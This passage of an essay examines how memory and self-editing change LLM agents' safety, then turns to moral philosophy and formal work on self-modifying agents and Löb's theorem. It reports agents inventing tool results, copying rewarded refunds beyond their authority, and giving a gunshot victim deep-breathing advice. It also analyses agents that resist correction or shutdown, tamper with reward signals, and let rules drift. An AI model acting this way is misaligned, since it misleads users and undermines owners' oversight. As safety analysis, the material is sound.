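| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The extra text made almost no difference, so the content of the experience probably caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They concluded that the stored experience mostly described how to complete a task and rarely when to stop. Retrieving more of it made the agent less safe, even though each entry was harmless.

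An agent can start acting less safely without its judgement getting worse. In simulated household tasks, 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's changes from safe to unsafe behaviour happened mainly because its memory helped it produce output in the right format. The model may have been just as willing to carry out the harmful instruction before, but unable to. When agents also stored experiences of refusing harmful requests, they did less harm but refused more harmless requests.

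Memory may affect honesty too. Shao and colleagues gave two models 30 tasks that needed a tool and made sure the tool didn't work. Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 22 tasks with a memory of past plans and 19 without it, and GPT-4.1 did so in 21 and 18. These differences are too small to be strong evidence on their own. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) also reports that truthfulness fell in groups of agents that evolved without outside correction, and that it fell more sharply when the agents changed through memory than through further training.

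### Copying what earned good ratings

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models of 2025 a memory in which the wrong kind of behaviour had earned good feedback. They wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In one customer-service case, refunds had earned high satisfaction scores and explanations had earned low ones. The agent issued a refund when a customer only asked about the exchange policy. In a medical case, Gemini-2.5-Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

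The models gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases on average, but never when they had no memory. In the one run for which the paper gives separate counts, GPT-5 was unsafe in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 39. The paper's claim that top models including GPT-5 acted against the interests of users or other stakeholders in more than 60% of cases is therefore true of the average but not of every model.

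Across the seven models in that run, 90% of customer-service responses were unsafe, compared with only 31% of finance responses. Shao and colleagues suggest that requests with serious consequences are more likely to trigger a model's safety training. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user with the gunshot wound to call emergency services, although hospital referrals had a low success rate in its memory. Its stated reason for ignoring the scores was that the user's life was in danger.

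The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so this test shows how models respond to a biased memory but not how often an agent would write one. The prompt for the service agent also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. A model that gave refunds was therefore partly following the prompt, although nobody had told it to ignore the customer's question.

The researchers also let a memory develop by itself. A service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and its memory recorded the score for each response. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the rate of unsafe responses rose suddenly. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds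 with good ratings.

A sudden change matters for oversight, because an owner who had reviewed the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. But this was one agent with ten test requests, and the researchers inferred the cause from its logs without testing it by removing that one record and running the agent again. There is also some doubt about where the ratings came from, because the rating prompt in the paper's appendix doesn't match the refund scenario. It describes a shopper who gives high scores only when a salesperson lies about a drone.

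### Newer models and other warnings

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) followed up with 40 cases of the same design on eleven newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses, calculated here from the published scores.

| Setting | No memory | Biased memory | Biased memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
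| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a large exception to the averages. It gave no unsafe responses in any of the four settings, with or without the biased memory, while the other ten models were unsafe in at least 90% of customer-service cases. Memory can still make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less safe, since Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary experience made it carry out more harmful web requests.

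The sales figures are harder to interpret because many models behaved badly even without a memory. The warning reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe sales responses from 100% to zero but left its unsafe customer-service responses at 100%. For two other models, unsafe sales responses rose by 20 points after the warning, but that is only two cases out of ten. The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

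In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a tool for correcting memory worked better in some tests than a safety warning in the prompt. They gave models a memory containing misleading advice, then simulated users who rewarded risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. By the third round, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 83% of questions, compared with 54% with the warning and 27% when it could also correct its memory. For tasks carried out with other software tools, the figures were 90%, 86% and 82%. A later section covers such safeguards.

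Experience can also make an agent's conduct safer. In another part of the 2026 follow-up, OpenClaw agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could edit their own persona files. The researchers then tested four models on web pages containing hidden malicious instructions, using the original persona file and one that an agent had edited. The edited file reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-32B from 53% to 33% and made the other three models slightly or moderately more resistant. About a third of the most popular posts on the network discussed safety, which may explain the improvement. The test measured only resistance to attack, not ethical judgement in general, but it suggests that self-editing doesn't always make an agent less safe. The outcome seems to depend on what the experience rewards or repeats.

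### What an ethical error is

Shao and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge which responses were unsafe and checked its verdicts against those of doctoral students with expertise in safety. Gemini and the students disagreed on at most two of the 40 cases for any model. Such agreement is unsurprising when the question is as clear-cut as whether someone with a bullet wound should go to hospital.

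Other cases are less clear. Suppose a shop gives refunds for thirty days after purchase, and a pensioner's kettle breaks on the forty-fifth day and she can't afford another. Under the shop's written policy, an agent that refunds her without asking has exceeded the authority the owner gave it. But nobody can tell from the policy, the accounts or the ratings whether the thirty-day limit is fair to her.

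Ordinary checks can catch some errors in an ethical judgement. An agent deciding on a refund may have the facts wrong, for example if the customer broke the kettle by dropping it. It may also treat like cases differently, granting a refund to a polite customer and refusing one to a rude customer with the same complaint. Even after such errors are corrected, two reasonable people may disagree about the refund. Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths would say that at least one of them is mistaken. Others would say that a moral judgement is mistaken only if it would not survive careful reflection. On either view, people need a way to assess the judgement without a measurement to compare it with.

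### Adjusting rules and judgements to each other

Reflective equilibrium is the dominant method in moral philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. It means adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they agree.

Nelson Goodman introduced the idea of reflective equilibrium in 1955, though not the name, to explain what justifies the rules of logic. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, he held that we justify a particular inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify the rule by showing that it agrees with the inferences we accept. Neither always has priority, so we can give up a rule that leads to an unacceptable inference, or reject an inference that breaks a rule we want to keep.

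John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He began with considered judgements, which a person makes when well informed, calm and without a personal stake in the result. The person then looks for principles that explain these judgements and, when a principle and a judgement conflict, revises whichever seems weaker. Rawls called even firm convictions, such as the belief that religious intolerance is wrong, only "provisional fixed points".

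In the kettle case, the shop's principle is to give refunds only within thirty days. A person thinking about the policy also feels sure that the shop should refund a customer who got an electric shock from a kettle on the fortieth day, so she changes the principle to allow late refunds for dangerous faults. The new principle also covers toasters, which she hadn't considered. She finds that result acceptable and keeps the change. If the new principle had required a refund for every old appliance with a frayed cable, she might have revised it again or decided that her first reaction was too generous.

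Philosophers distinguish narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person looks for principles that fit her initial judgements and makes only minor corrections. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a philosophy course, describes the first steps as listing one's moral judgements, filtering out the poor ones and proposing principles. In the wide version, an ideal that nobody fully reaches, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant knowledge from fields such as psychology and economics. Any of these may lead her to abandon an initial judgement.

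*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, presents a formal model of reflective equilibrium, with a set of commitments and a theory meant to systematize them. An agent that compares its rules with its verdicts on past cases and edits both is doing something close to narrow reflective equilibrium.

### A coherent set of judgements can still be wrong

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that confidence in a moral judgement gives no reason to think it credible. If the starting judgements are bad, making them fit together may only produce what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "coherent fiction". Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined, as an extreme case, someone who starts with the firm judgement that killing at random is morally required. The method of making judgements fit together doesn't exclude that judgement in advance, and the person might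 still hold it at the end.

The shop agent could reach a coherent fiction in a more ordinary way. It judges that the kettle refund was right because the customer was pleased, and adopts the principle that good service means pleased customers. The thirty-day limit conflicts with this principle, so the agent reinterprets the limit as guidance for customers who don't complain. Its principle, verdicts and reading of the policy are now consistent, but the owner is losing money on refunds she never approved.

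The main reply is that this objection works best against the narrow version of reflective equilibrium. The wide version makes a person consider rival principles and outside knowledge, which gives her many chances to discover that her starting judgements were bad. T. M. Scanlon added that someone can search conscientiously for reflective equilibrium and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles. When two people end up with different principles, he would have them compare the steps each took. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise presents the method as an account of when a belief is justified, not when it is true.

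Wider criticism helps only if it is independent of the judgements it is supposed to test. Norman Daniels therefore proposed that a background theory used to support a moral principle must not rest on the same judgements that already support the principle. Suppose the shop agent defends its refund principle with the general theory that generous companies keep their customers. If it derived this theory from the forty refund transcripts, the theory doesn't test the principle independently. A study of other shops would, as would the owner's explanation of why she set the limit.

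Rawls's conditions for considered judgements also exclude much of what an agent learns from ratings. He set aside judgements by people who stand to gain from the result. An agent doesn't profit from refunds as a person might, but if its software uses customer ratings to mark actions as successes, its verdicts will tend to favour whatever raises those ratings. Its verdicts on its own refunds are therefore poor starting points, however consistent they are.

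More reflection may not remove such influences. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 experiment in which professional philosophers' judgements varied with the order and wording of the cases, and expertise didn't reduce the effect. A defender of wide reflective equilibrium can reply that people should correct for such findings. Critics such as Joseph Raz and Peter Singer object that a method that can absorb every criticism in this way gives hardly any guidance. For an agent, the defender's reply seems sound in principle but hard to carry out alone. A model can list rival principles and objections, but the same weights that produced the original judgement determine how much each objection counts. The agent's reflection becomes wide in the relevant sense when some of the arguments come from people who can insist on them.

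### Twenty small changes to a spending limit

The philosopher David Copp also objected that a person's reflective equilibrium may change over time even if the facts do not, so the standard of justification drifts. This drift is easy to see in numerical rules.

Suppose the shop's agent also buys supplies, and its memory contains a rule to ask the owner before spending more than $50. The agent may propose a new limit and accepts any proposal within 10% of the current one. If every change is the largest allowed increase, the limit after n changes is

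L(n) = 50 × 1.1ⁿ

| Changes | New limit | Increase over the previous limit | Increase over the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $55.00 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | $60.50 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | $80.53 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | $129.69 | 10% | 159% |
| 20 | $336.37 | 10% | 573% |

Suppose an agent can spend up to $50 without asking, and it approves any increase of up to 10% over its current limit. After 20 increases of 10%, each of which passes this check, it can spend about $336 without asking. If it had compared every proposal with the original $50, it would have rejected the second increase. The check limits the size of each increase but not the total. Reducing the tolerance to 1% only slows the process, since the limit would still pass $336 after 192 increases.

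Even if only 15 of the 20 changes raise the limit by 10% and the other five lower it by 10%, it ends at about $123. The records may well contain more reasons to raise the limit than to lower it. Asking for permission delays a purchase and sometimes irritates the owner, and the transcripts show both. A purchase that the owner would have refused may leave no trace if she never notices it.

Ethical rules rarely contain a number, and this makes small changes harder to add up. Suppose the shop's agent starts with the first of these rules and adopts the others one at a time:

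- Discuss an order only with the customer who placed it.
- Discuss an order with the customer or with someone the customer has asked to help.
- Discuss an order with the customer or with someone who seems to be helping.
- Discuss an order with anyone who knows the order number.

Each rule is similar to the one before, so a model that compared only consecutive versions might accept them all. The last rule would let an abusive former partner with an old receipt find out where a customer now lives.

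The agent can make the longer comparison only if the original rule still exists. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a memory system that keeps entries based on task performance tends to discard those that matter for safety, leaving the agent with no record that a constraint existed. The owner should therefore keep both the original rule and the 10% tolerance where the agent cannot rewrite them. The tolerance needs this protection because an agent that can edit its own test faces a deeper problem, which the next section examines using formal results on changing one's utility function.

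Human approval doesn't prevent this kind of drift if the person sees only the latest change. An owner asked every month to raise the limit by 10% may agree each time, and the limit would reach $336 in under two years. She would probably decide differently if the request also listed the original limit and the total increase.

### When the original rule is wrong

Always comparing changes with the original rule would stop the spending limit from reaching $336, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the original. If the shop grows to ten times its size, a $50 limit may force the owner to approve every order of packing tape.

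The privacy rules show why this is also a moral problem. The original rule forbids a deaf customer from discussing an order through an interpreter, a case the owner probably never considered. The second rule corrects this mistake and still protects the customer, because she chooses who helps her. This change is plausibly moral learning, although it weakens the original restriction just as the later rules do. The shop would reject all three changes if it compared each one strictly with the original rule, but might accept all three if it compared each one with the previous version. It needs a way to accept the second rule and reject the fourth.

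Philosophers disagree about how much weight initial judgements deserve. Catherine Elgin argued for a presumption in favour of commitments that seem reasonable at the outset, because otherwise a system of beliefs might become coherent only by ignoring whatever conflicts with it. Michael DePaul described a more radical version of reflective equilibrium, in which someone may undergo a moral conversion and reject most of what she first believed. Elgin's position offers some protection against drift, while DePaul's allows for a person raised with deep prejudices who later sees that they are wrong.

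Confidence is a poor guide to which initial judgements to keep. Rawls allowed people to discard judgements they make with hesitation. But the encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who feels some attraction to equality and liberty but isn't sure of it. Discarding the hesitant judgements would remove the ones most likely to improve that person's views. An agent that deletes entries with low confidence scores could similarly lose its doubts about a bad rule.

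A workable compromise for the shop is to treat the original rule as the default. The agent could change the limit by itself if it stayed within 10% of the last one the owner approved. Any larger change would need her agreement, and stronger reasons the further the new limit was from the original. This slows drift while still letting the agent learn. It leaves open which reasons are good, a question that the proposals for telling drift from learning address.

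### Ways to tell learning from drift

One proposal is to ask whether the earlier self would accept the reasons for the change. A person can only imagine her earlier self, but an agent's owner can come close to consulting the agent's earlier self by loading a saved copy of the original memory into the same model, if the developer still offers it. She can then show the restored agent the new rule and the reasons for it. The agent might approve an interpreter for a deaf customer because this serves the purpose of the original privacy rule. It might also reject a change that it would have accepted in small steps if it sees the whole rise from $50 to $336.

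The refund lesson is a hard case for this test because the earlier agent accepted the reasons for it. When that agent approved the lesson, it had only the original rules and three transcripts. An earlier version of an agent can share the tendency that caused the error, especially when it runs on the same weights.

The test can also reject good changes. In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, Millgram (2014) discusses Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji's view that it is normally very difficult to dislodge a carefully worked-out ethical position with considerations its holder accepts as legitimate. Someone whose whole outlook rests on a prejudice may have an answer to every argument against it, so requiring her earlier self's consent would make the prejudice permanent.

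Another approach is to seek agreement from the people the rule affects. Some philosophers have developed public versions of reflective equilibrium to do this. In his later work, Rawls looked for political principles that people with different religions and moral outlooks could each accept for their own reasons. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit revised their theory of social disadvantage after interviewing disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them. For the shop, this would mean asking the owner, staff and a range of customers about the refund rule. Their views would be evidence from outside the agent's memory, which is an advantage over further self-review.

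However, people's agreement can easily mislead. The simulated users in Xie and colleagues' tests approved of risky shortcuts, and this approval made several models less safe. Llama-3.3-70B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 81% to 90% in the third round when users gave such feedback. The people asked need to know the risks and to include those who could be harmed. A refund pleases the customer who receives it, but the owner and future customers may pay for it.

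Even informed agreement can be wrong. Suppose the owner, the staff and nearly every customer would prefer the shop not to send drivers from a particular ethnic minority. A unanimity rule would protect the drivers if they objected, but it would also let the customers veto a change from a discriminatory policy to a fair one. The owner then has to make an ethical judgement about whose objections count and why.

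A more cautious proposal is to allow changes that people can reverse. The shop could try a new refund rule for a month, keep the old one and compare the results. Shao and colleagues recommend recording every self-modification, keeping earlier versions that an owner can restore, and requiring human review before an agent changes its fundamental goals or safety constraints. A trial also allows moral learning that a fixed rule would prevent, because people can see a rule's consequences before committing to it.

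Restoring an old rule does not undo what the agent did under the new one. If the agent raises its spending limit, the owner can return most of the supplies it bought, but if it loosens a privacy rule and gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, nobody can take the address back. The agent should therefore need stronger grounds for changing the privacy rule than for changing the spending limit, even if both changes are equally easy to reverse in the memory file.

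Keeping the old rule can have irreversible effects too. Suppose a customer stops responding while describing severe chest pain, and the agent's rules forbid it to share her address with anyone. If the agent changes the rule and gives her address to an ambulance service, it can't undo the disclosure, but the harm from waiting for approval can't be undone either. Reversibility therefore gives no reason to prefer the original rule in this case.

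A trial also needs someone to judge how it went. If the shop tests its refund rule for a month and the agent measures success by star ratings, the trial will appear to go well because refunds raise ratings, which is why the agent adopted the rule. Before the trial, the owner could instead set a limit on refund costs and choose which complaints she will read herself.

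## When the agent can rewrite the standard it judges by

Suppose the shop's agent accepts a change to its memory if the change helps it resolve complaints within the shop's policy. One night it considers replacing this standard with a simpler one, which is to accept any change that brings in more stars. If it makes the swap, the refund lesson will pass easily, and so will every similar lesson after it.

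Theorists usually represent a standard as a utility function, which gives a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. They then ask whether an agent that could edit its own utility function would have any reason to do so.

### Why an agent might keep its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) summarizes his reasoning that a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent also work towards it. If the shop agent adopts the star standard tonight, tomorrow's agent will hand out refunds and stop investigating faults. That future is worse by the standard the agent has tonight, and the extra stars don't make up for it because tonight's standard gives them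 no weight. In the same way, a mother would refuse a drug that made her content to neglect her children.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine with a similar test. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite is better according to its current utility function. A rewrite that changed the machine's goals would have to pass the same test.

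### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues showed that Omohundro's argument holds for some agents but not others, depending on how they calculate the value of an action. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and chooses its utility function for the next step, which may be the one it already has. In a second version, the agent instead chooses its next policy, the rule that selects an action based on everything that has happened so far.

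Let uₜ be the agent's utility function at step t, πₜ its policy, and hₖ the history of actions and observations up to step k. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. E is the average over the outcomes the agent considers possible, and each sum runs from the present step, k = t, into the indefinite future.

| Agent | What it maximizes | Policy that it expects to choose later actions |
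|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ] | The present one, πₜ |
| Ignorant | E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ) ] | The present one, πₜ |
| Realistic | E[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ) ] | Whichever it will have by then, πₖ |

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. The ignorant and realistic agents both score the future by their present utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account that changing itself will change how it acts.

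An invented example shows what each does when offered an easier standard. Under its present standard, the shop agent scores 1 on a day when it resolves every complaint within policy and 0 on a day when it resolves none. Its average is 0.8. The easier standard scores every day 1 whatever happens. An agent with that standard has no reason to resolve anything, so suppose its average by the old standard falls to 0.3. With γ = 0.9, a constant daily score of x is worth 10x in total.

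| Agent | Value of keeping the standard | Value of adopting the easier one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Adopts it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 3.5 | Keeps the old one |

The 3.5 is the sum of 0.8 for today, when the agent still acts on its old standard, and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for all later days.

The hedonistic agent's score of 10 is the highest possible, since no day can score more than 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can score higher than switching to a utility function that always returns 1. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it change its own utility function. It sets the function to 1, so chess no longer affects its score. In the worst case, it then acts only to survive and to stop anyone from restoring the old function. It might instead do nothing to prevent a shutdown, and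 Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which result.

The ignorant agent has no reason to seek or avoid an easier standard. It could damage itself by accident because it values harmful and harmless rewrites equally.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that function. An agent with an optimal policy won't adopt a successor that would act worse after some possible observation, because it gives every observation a nonzero probability and the successor therefore has a lower expected value. Any successor it does adopt is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. The designer doesn't have to forbid or penalize self-modification, and the agent can still make harmless changes, such as adopting faster code that makes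 the same decisions.

### How far the result reaches

The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do, that its first policy is already optimal, and that nobody else edits it. It also assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility depends on which changes it has made to itself. Everitt and colleagues present this as a theory of ideal rationality, which more intelligent agents might approach.

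Agents built on language models are far from that ideal. They don't calculate expected sums over all possible futures, and they often store lessons without foreseeing the effects. The shop agent can make the same mistakes as the ignorant and hedonistic agents without wanting an easy life. It most resembles the ignorant agent when it approves "refunds please customers" without predicting how the line will change its next forty decisions. It would resemble the hedonistic agent if it adopted the star standard because that standard would make its work look excellent.

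In this model, an agent can change its behaviour without modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard learning algorithm follows a single policy throughout, even as experience changes its actions, because the policy already specifies how to respond to each history. By the same reasoning, an agent whose fixed software writes its daily notes is still following one policy. The theorem applies more naturally to an agent that edits the instructions it uses to review those notes.

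Even an ideal realistic agent protects its utility function but not the information the function receives. The chess agent would refuse to change its goal of winning, but it might tamper with the chess program to make it report a win. If the shop agent's standard were to earn five-star ratings, the agent could keep that standard and write the ratings itself.

### Preserving a standard that was wrong from the start

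Suppose the owner told the agent to keep each complaint open for as short a time as possible. The agent finds that refunding everything is fastest, and the average complaint stays open for one hour. The owner sees her mistake and wants to replace the standard with "solve the customer's problem", which would take six hours on average. By the agent's current standard, six hours is much worse than one. A realistic agent therefore has the same reason to resist the owner's correction as to refuse a utility function that always returns 1.

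Explaining the mistake to the agent doesn't help, because even if it understands that the owner meant something else, its utility function measures hours and gives no weight to what she meant. Both corruption and correction look like losses by the current standard, so the agent can't use that standard to tell them apart. Always comparing ethical rules with the original version has the same drawback.

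Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and two related ones. If a designer builds an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value, a realistic version will have an incentive to stop learning, because its future self would pursue something other than its present goal. It may also have an incentive to stop exploring. Trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the expected score, so the agent could modify itself to never try them. That would make a false belief permanent if only an untried action could disprove it, as with the island agent that had stopped placing blocks.

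### Uncertainty about one's own goals

One reply is to give the agent a goal defined by the owner's wishes and leave it uncertain what they are. Suppose the shop agent estimates a 70% chance that the owner wants complaints closed quickly and a 30% chance that she wants them solved. It scores 1 for pursuing the right aim and 0 for the wrong one. If it acts on its best guess, its expected score is 0.7. If it asks her and accepts the answer, it loses 0.05 for the delay and scores 0.95. The owner's correction is therefore valuable by the agent's own standard. Her answer changes the agent's beliefs about how to satisfy its utility function but not the function itself, so the agent has no reason to stop learning.

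With these numbers, though, the agent asks only when it is less than 95% sure. An agent that became very confident for bad reasons, such as a long run of good ratings, would stop asking when it most needed correction.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that an agent that is uncertain about what is right can learn values by observing people, but still has an incentive to resist changes to the framework it learns with, even if that framework is flawed. The mistake is then in how the agent learns its goal, rather than in the goal itself. For example, the shop agent's framework might treat customers' ratings as evidence of what the owner wants. When she tries to remove that assumption, the agent still relies on it to evaluate the change, so it calculates that the new framework would make it worse at discovering her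 wishes and has a reason to resist.

A second reply is to design agents that accept correction. Soares and Fallenstein call this corrigible reasoning, in which an agent treats itself as incomplete and possibly flawed in dangerous ways. They doubt that penalties for deceiving or manipulating people would achieve it, because an agent could still have an incentive to resist and look for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The shutdown problem is a small version of this difficulty. The task is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. An agent has a reason to keep people away from the button if shutting down scores less than carrying on, and a reason to get someone to press it if shutting down scores more. As of 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory formal account of corrigibility.

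The owner can also keep the standard where the agent cannot rewrite it, as with the original spending limit. The agent doesn't have to want correction for this to work, but it must not get around the restriction. The restriction protects only the wording of the standard, which the agent still has to interpret.

### Changing only what one can prove

A realistic agent that keeps the right standard can still misjudge what a change will do. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids such misjudgements by requiring a proof that a change will be beneficial before making it. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

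The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms, which are statements it may assume without proof. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment, the resources that computing uses, and the utility function. In the standard version, the utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime.

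The proof searcher works through possible rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher. The search program can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, each of which adds an axiom or a valid inference, so it can't add a false step.

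The comparison with leaving the code alone is strict because the unchanged machine would keep searching for other rewrites. Suppose one rewrite would raise future reward by 5, but without it the machine would find another worth 8, after further search that reduces reward by 1. Leaving the code alone is then worth 7, so the first rewrite fails the test even though it would be an improvement. Schmidhuber therefore calls every accepted change globally optimal, meaning that the machine could not have done better by waiting for an alternative. This holds relative to the machine's axioms and utility function, which the proof assumes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme for self-improving programs that carries over the same guarantee and supplies both the axioms and the utility function as read-only data.

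The machine cannot make a good change unless it can prove the change's value. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so some improvements would be out of reach even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also run out of time and memory on many provable ones. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This reply is hard to accept for ordinary engineering, where people adopt changes every day because a trial went well. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on how a developer trained the underlying model, and nobody has axioms that would prove which. The shop agent would likewise need axioms about customers to prove that a change was an improvement.

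### Why an agent can't vouch for its own reasoning

Proof is also harder when the new version will make its own decisions. Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning about a more capable successor Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent cannot check in advance what such a successor will do in every situation. If it could, it would already know the successor's best moves, and the successor wouldn't be smarter. The agent therefore needs a general argument. A natural one is that the successor reasons as the agent does and the agent's reasoning is sound, so the successor's is too.

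Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, rules this argument out for formal systems. Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". For any statement φ:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

The part in brackets expresses trust in T, meaning that if T proves φ, then φ is true. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out, T can prove this implication only when it can already prove φ itself.

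Applied to an agent that wants to replace itself, the theorem works as follows:

1. The agent reasons in T and will adopt a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. The successor also reasons in T, and takes an action b once T proves the statement "b is safe".
3. The agent doesn't know which actions the successor will consider. It therefore has to prove, for every possible b, that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
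4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular b only if T already proves "b is safe".
5. The agent can therefore give general approval only if it has a proof that every possible action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If T proves only true statements, no such proof exists.

The extreme case is the statement 0 = 1. Proving "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that T is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false. If T itself proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

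The theorem's short proof uses three properties of T, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If T proves a sentence, it also proves that it proves that sentence (necessitation). If T proves an implication and its first part, it proves the second part, and T can prove this fact about itself (axiom K). T also proves □φ → □□φ for every φ (axiom 4). The proof also uses a self-referring sentence ψ, built so that T proves ψ is equivalent to "□ψ → φ".

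1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), from the way ψ is built.
2. By necessitation and axiom K, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Axiom 4 gives □ψ → □□ψ, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. If T also proves □φ → φ, it follows that T proves □ψ → φ.
5. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ and, by necessitation, □ψ.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves φ.

An agent can still approve particular changes. For example, it can prove that a faster sorting program gives the same output as the old one. No theorem stops a language model from writing "the new version reasons as I do, so it is fine" and accepting the new version, but that reasoning would not be a proof, and it would be circular as evidence.

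### Ways round Löb's theorem

An agent that reasons in a stronger system can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker one. Let T₁ be the system T₀ with an added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₈. The tenth successor reasons in T₀ and cannot approve another in this way. An agent that replaced itself every night could therefore do so for only ten nights, and each version could prove less than the one before.

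Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for agents that avoid this decline. A tiling agent approves the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which approves another, like a pattern of tiles that can continue indefinitely. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the simplest way of formalizing such an agent. According to Soares and Fallenstein, later work on simplified models found partial solutions. In response to the objection that real agents will rely on probabilities instead of strict proof, they point out that many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts to combine logic with probability.

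*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* extends the problem to the logics that economists, philosophers and computer scientists commonly use to model knowledge and belief, several of which become inconsistent when the agents they describe can reason about their own reasoning. The paper presents two alternatives that avoid this. Löb's theorem follows from the three conditions and the self-referring sentence, so any such logic has to give up one of these or restrict how far an agent trusts itself.

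Another option is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a successor that can reason but not act. The first agent needs to accept only particular conclusions, without trusting in advance everything the successor might conclude. For a machine that edits its own code, this could mean restricting which parts it may rewrite. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system that estimates how plausible claims are, and revises its estimates when it sees new arguments, might be able to trust itself without contradiction. Nobody had built such an estimator when the paper appeared.

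The problem may also not need a full solution. In the online discussion of *seeking collaborators*, a commenter accepts that the problem matters for a system that improves itself to superintelligence, but would prefer research that assumes a fixed upper level, where the learning procedure stays the same while the system it produces becomes very capable. This approach seems more relevant for agents that rewrite only their memory, because the model's weights and much of the consolidation software are already fixed. It depends on the agent being unable to edit the upper level.

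### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues replaces the proof with an experiment. It starts with one simple coding agent that has tools for running commands and editing files. The agent rewrites its own code while the language model's weights stay fixed, so all its changes are stored outside the model, as memory is.

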